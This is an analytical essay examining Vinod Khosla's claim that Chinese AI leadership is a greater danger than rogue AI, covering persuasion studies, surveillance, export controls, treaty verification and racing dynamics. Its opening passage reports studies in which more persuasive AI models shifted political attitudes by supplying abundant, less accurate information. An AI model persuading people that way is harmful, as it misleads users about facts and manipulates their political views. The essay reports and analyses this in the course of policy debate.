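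*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in Science the same month. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them large amounts of factual-sounding information, and the more persuasive ones tended to be less accurate. Pappu writes in *How AI threatens the communities that sustain democracy* that models optimised to persuade produced the largest shift, 25 points. He also estimates that personalised messages for every registered voter in America would cost less than $1 million.

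The people in these studies had agreed to take part and knew they were talking to an AI. A covert campaign would first have to find voters willing to discuss politics with a stranger. About 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election, so reversing it would have meant converting some 40,000 of Trump's voters there. Suppose one conversation in 25 changed a vote, which is generous, because a four-point shift on an attitude scale doesn't mean that 4% of people switch sides. The campaign would then have needed a million conversations with Trump voters there. Software could hold that many conversations cheaply, but getting a million people to take part would be difficult.

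This danger is worth taking seriously, but it does not depend on who wins the AI race. Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. Iran and Russia ran influence campaigns in 2024 without leading in AI, and China could do the same.

Khosla's warning is also hard to reconcile with his expectation that personal AIs will shield people from manipulation. Assistants that can protect people from domestic advertisers and political propaganda should also offer some protection from Chinese bots. His reassurance about manipulation at home doesn't hold if they can't protect people from those bots.

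### Surveillance and a China past its peak

Khosla writes that leading in 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, would let China "surveil all citizens in 100+ countries" through their telecom systems and TikTok. Chinese spying on phone networks is well established. In December 2024, American officials said that a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecom companies. But the group did this when China did not lead in AI and the United States had largely kept Chinese equipment out of its major networks.

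AI would matter more for analyzing the data once it is collected. A spy agency can record millions of calls but can't hire enough people to listen to them, whereas AI can transcribe and search them cheaply. That makes mass surveillance more dangerous, but existing models can already do much of this analysis, so an American lead would not take the ability away from China.

Lastly, Khosla suggests that if an ageing population, slow growth and heavy debt cause China to peak within a decade, it may become more desperate to win while it still can. This is the opposite of the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley made a fuller version of Khosla's argument in their 2022 book *Danger Zone*, citing Germany before the First World War and Japan before Pearl Harbor.

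History does not clearly support this argument. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost ground to its rivals, and found that the declining power cut back its commitments in at least 11 of them. The argument also fits poorly with the rest of Khosla's case. A China weakened by debt and a shrinking workforce is less likely to choose the world's political system, though it might still start a war over Taiwan.

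If Khosla is right that a declining China would be desperate, an American push for an overwhelming lead in AI could increase the danger. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, on how Beijing might react if it believed American companies were close to AI that matches people at most intellectual work. FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

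## What the ranking leads him to want from government

Khosla judges AI policy mainly by whether it helps the United States stay ahead of China. He opposes a slowdown, heavy regulation and international treaties because he expects all of them to make America lose its lead. He supports export controls, secrecy about the best American models and bringing in large numbers of talented foreigners. He also wants the government to pay for more safety research to deal with rogue AI, which he considers the smaller danger.

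### Regulation and safety research

In an interview with Rajvanshi (2024), *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*, Khosla said that regulation has a role but that "how much, and when" matter, and that Europe had gone too far. He called President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "reasonably balanced", though he had rated it only "okay" at a conference that Newcomer covered. The order required companies to report safety tests on any model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, but not to wait for approval.

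He was much harsher about SB 1047, a California bill from 2024. It would have required developers who spent over $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A month later Khosla called its author, state senator Scott Wiener, "clueless" about the national security dangers of AI, according to Founders' Daily Briefing's *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author*. Wiener called the remark arrogant and pointed out that he had worked on the bill with Geoffrey Hinton.

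Khosla objected partly that a state legislator should not be managing a global risk, which is a fair argument for a federal law. But the bill's shutdown rule closely resembled the "off switches" he had asked for in his essay weeks earlier. He wanted those only "after appropriate research and testing", so he may have thought the bill premature. He has not said who should decide when that testing is complete.

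He also doubts that governments can regulate AI. In Albergotti (2024), *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*, he said that companies' plans change every six months while government policy can't change that fast, and that the state can't match salaries of a million dollars or more. This is a real difficulty, but a government can license outside specialists to test AI systems, as it does with financial auditors.

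He is more generous toward safety research, which he told Rajvanshi should be the main use of national funding for universities. But he thought it would be "going too far" to require that researchers can fully explain a model before a company releases it, and he believed all the major developers were already paying attention to safety. Under his plan, companies would continue at full speed while researchers tried to keep up, with no consequences if the researchers fell behind.

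### Chips, closed models and talent

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and American companies design most of the best ones, so Washington can restrict China's supply. Khosla called for "strong export controls" in his undated piece, and in December 2023 he said he "absolutely" supported controls on chips. Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, also argued for controls in Senate testimony, saying that of the factors the United States can control, access to chips and chipmaking tools matters most to China's catching up (Chhabra, 2025).

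But Gordon notes that the controls also pushed Chinese companies to invest in domestic production, and that Huawei now makes partial substitutes for Nvidia's best chips. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders despite the controls, though they might have been closer without them.

Khosla's own support for the controls is now unclear. In a March 2026 interview with Fortune, he said that he "mostly" agreed with the Trump administration's AI policy, then said in the same answer that he agreed with all of it. At the time, Gordon reports, Trump had rolled back some restrictions during trade talks and was considering letting Nvidia sell China a limited number of AI chips in return for a share of the revenue. Trump had also revoked the Biden order that Khosla had praised. Khosla can't consistently want strong controls and agree with loosening them, though he may have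 been endorsing the administration's general push to win rather than each decision.

The government has since tightened at least one part of the controls. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad instead of importing them. In 2024 Khosla told Albergotti that putting a data centre in the Middle East was "probably fine", as long as technology still in development stayed at home. He did not raise the issue of who rents the chips, which the new rule addresses.

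Khosla also wants American companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models secret. According to OODA Loop, he urged congressional staff to support this in May 2024. He had earlier compared publishing the models to publishing the Manhattan Project, though in an essay that September he called nuclear weapons a misleading comparison for AI. Yann LeCun complained that people were invoking military and economic security to lobby against open models (Fortune, 2024). Secrecy gives less protection against China now that Chinese companies publish models nearly as good. It would still help against rogue AI, because a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

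Khosla disagrees with Trump most sharply on immigration. He has asked Congress for a "talent importation bill", separate from the wider fight over immigration. In July 2025 he said that immigration policy threatened American competitiveness in AI more than electricity shortages did (Stiffler, 2025, *'Talent drives everything'*). A year later he blamed that policy for Kimi K3, whose creator, Yang Zhilin, had studied at Carnegie Mellon University and then built his company in China.

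Yang is a poor example, however. Russ Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, wrote that there was "a lot of confusion and misinformation" about Yang's visa and his reasons for leaving. According to The National (2026), Salakhutdinov said that Yang had several opportunities to work for American technology companies. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, drew a different lesson from the same model and blamed regulation. Neither Khosla nor Sacks showed that the policy he disliked had produced Kimi K3. Khosla's broader point about talent is still sound, and someone who worries more about rogue AI could share it, since safety researchers immigrate too.

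Khosla describes all this as worthy of "wartime mobilization", but he does not want the government to direct industry as it did in the Second World War, when it told American carmakers to stop making cars and build tanks. He told Albergotti that capitalists should take the risks in AI because governments are too slow. He wants Washington to admit talented people, keep chips from China and bar foreign companies from opening AI research offices in the United States, but to let investors decide what to build.

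### Whether countries could verify an AI treaty

Khosla calls AI treaties "pointless" and "a fool's errand" because nobody could check whether China was complying. He argues that the use of AI, unlike the use of nuclear and biological weapons, is not obvious.

This comparison is wrong about biological weapons. The 1972 treaty that bans them has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme. Nuclear treaties work better because inspectors monitor the uranium and plutonium that a country needs to build a bomb, not because a nuclear explosion is hard to miss. The nearest equivalent to those materials in AI is computing power.

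Suppose a treaty required countries to declare any training run above 10^26 calculations, the threshold in Biden's order. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, would reach it in 29 days. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight years. Secretly exceeding the threshold quickly would therefore take a very large building and electricity supply, and satellites can spot both.

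Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways of checking compliance in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Some need no cooperation, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs records. Some need permission, such as inspections of data centres and chip factories. Others need changes to the chips. For example, a chip could answer a signal from a trusted server. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Nvidia built location software in 2025, but customers choose whether to install it.

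Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later rerun parts of the training to see whether the developer's records matched. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six overlapping layers of checks, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. They cautioned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

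| What a treaty might limit | What inspectors could check in 2026 | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Building large data centres | Location, size and power supply, largely from outside | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Owning advanced chips | New production, if chipmakers cooperate | All the chips already sold or smuggled |
| Training above a set amount of computing | Whether a known site has the capacity | Exactly what its chips computed |
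| Using AI for propaganda, spying or weapons | Very little | Most uses, since a finished model can run on a few machines |

Khosla is therefore right about the use of AI, and a treaty against Chinese propaganda bots would be close to worthless. But the people he is arguing with mostly want to limit the development of more powerful systems. Governments could partly verify such limits now, and could verify them better with a few years of work.

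Better algorithms would weaken such a treaty over time. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in less than 11 months. The treaty's threshold would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. The most useful checks also depend on China letting inspectors in.

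### Whether racing makes rogue AI more likely

Khosla treats China and rogue AI as separate dangers and asks which is larger. His critics reply that the policies he favours against China increase the danger of rogue AI. A company that fears losing a race has less time to test its models, and a rogue AI would not spare the country that built it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, made this point in a letter to three Chinese AI companies in September 2026: "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology" (quoted in IANS, *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, 2026).

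Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress equals its skill minus *s*, and the team with the most progress wins. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

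If one of two teams leads in skill by *d* and both know it, the team behind can win only by cutting its safety level to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore lower its safety level to win whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so *d*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without prompting the other team to do this.

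With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.3, the leader can be perfectly safe. If enmity rises to 1, so that each side thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader can manage a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

This model partly supports Khosla, because a bigger lead allows more safety, which is a good argument for chip controls. But the lead helps only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and Khosla wants to build a lead but opposes slowing down to take them. Talk of a "war" that democracies must not lose also raises enmity. The real situation is less stark than the model, because some safety work, such as training from human feedback, also makes products better, and a race in AI may have no single winner.

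Khosla could also be right that China is the greater risk and still be wrong about a slowdown, because whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much it would change each risk. Suppose the chance of losing to China is 50%, the chance of a rogue AI catastrophe is 5%, and losing would be a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. Counting each point of the chance of losing as a quarter of a point, China is the greater risk by 12.5 to 5. If a short slowdown raised the chance of losing to 52% and lowered the chance of catastrophe to 4%, it would add 0.5 to the risk from China and remove 1 from the risk of rogue AI, so it would be worth doing. If it raised the chance of losing to 60% for the same reduction in rogue AI risk, it would add 2.5 and be a mistake.

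### Pacing and the Chinese response

Khosla's best reply is that the United States might slow down alone, and Chinese companies could then catch up and build the dangerous systems anyway, perhaps with less care. Events in September 2026 gave him some support. *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Reuters journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry for its view after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed slower development. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Khanna had asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to join American companies in slowing down, and none replied by his 22 September deadline.

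This is good evidence that China will not slow down just because Americans ask. It is weaker evidence about whether Beijing would accept a binding deal that limited both countries, because Guo was responding to American executives, not to an offer from the American government, and he did not reject an agreement. Khanna took the companies' silence as a further reason for a treaty. He proposed that American and Chinese scientists develop the verification technology together, and asked the companies whether they would allow independent inspections.

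Amodei shares much of Khosla's fear of China but wants AI development to slow down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In November he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop the next one. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, which would partly address Khosla's worry about salaries.

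The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants to go much further. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

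Lifland also estimated that Amodei's waiting period, if it began in January 2027, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. With a lead of about three months, the United States could perhaps stay ahead despite the first delay, but not the second unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

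Khosla, Amodei and Lifland all want to keep China from winning a race to superintelligence, but Khosla recommends full speed, Amodei a modest slowdown and Lifland a pause. They differ mainly over how likely AI is to go rogue, how long making it safe will take and whether China would agree to a deal.

### His stake in OpenAI

Khosla's stake in OpenAI gives him a reason to oppose a slowdown, and most of the other policies he supports would also help the company. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a ban on publishing the best American models would remove some of its rivals at home. Khosla has little reason to object when people point out this conflict of interest, because he accused Musk of wanting a pause for commercial reasons, as Prakash reported.

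But critics make the same charge against people who want the opposite policy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. If both speeding up and slowing down can serve an AI company's interests, the charge does not show which policy is better. Altman, who also has every reason to want OpenAI to succeed, supported the September call to slow down.

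Khosla doesn't always argue for what would make him richer, either. He told Fortune that the government should tax capital gains at the same rate as ordinary income, which would cost an investor like him a great deal. His stake may still influence him, perhaps without his knowing. That possibility is a good reason to give little weight to claims that rest only on his judgement, above all that China is the greater risk by "orders of magnitude". It has no bearing on whether inspectors can verify a treaty or how quickly China would overtake a slower America, because other people can investigate those questions without relying on him.
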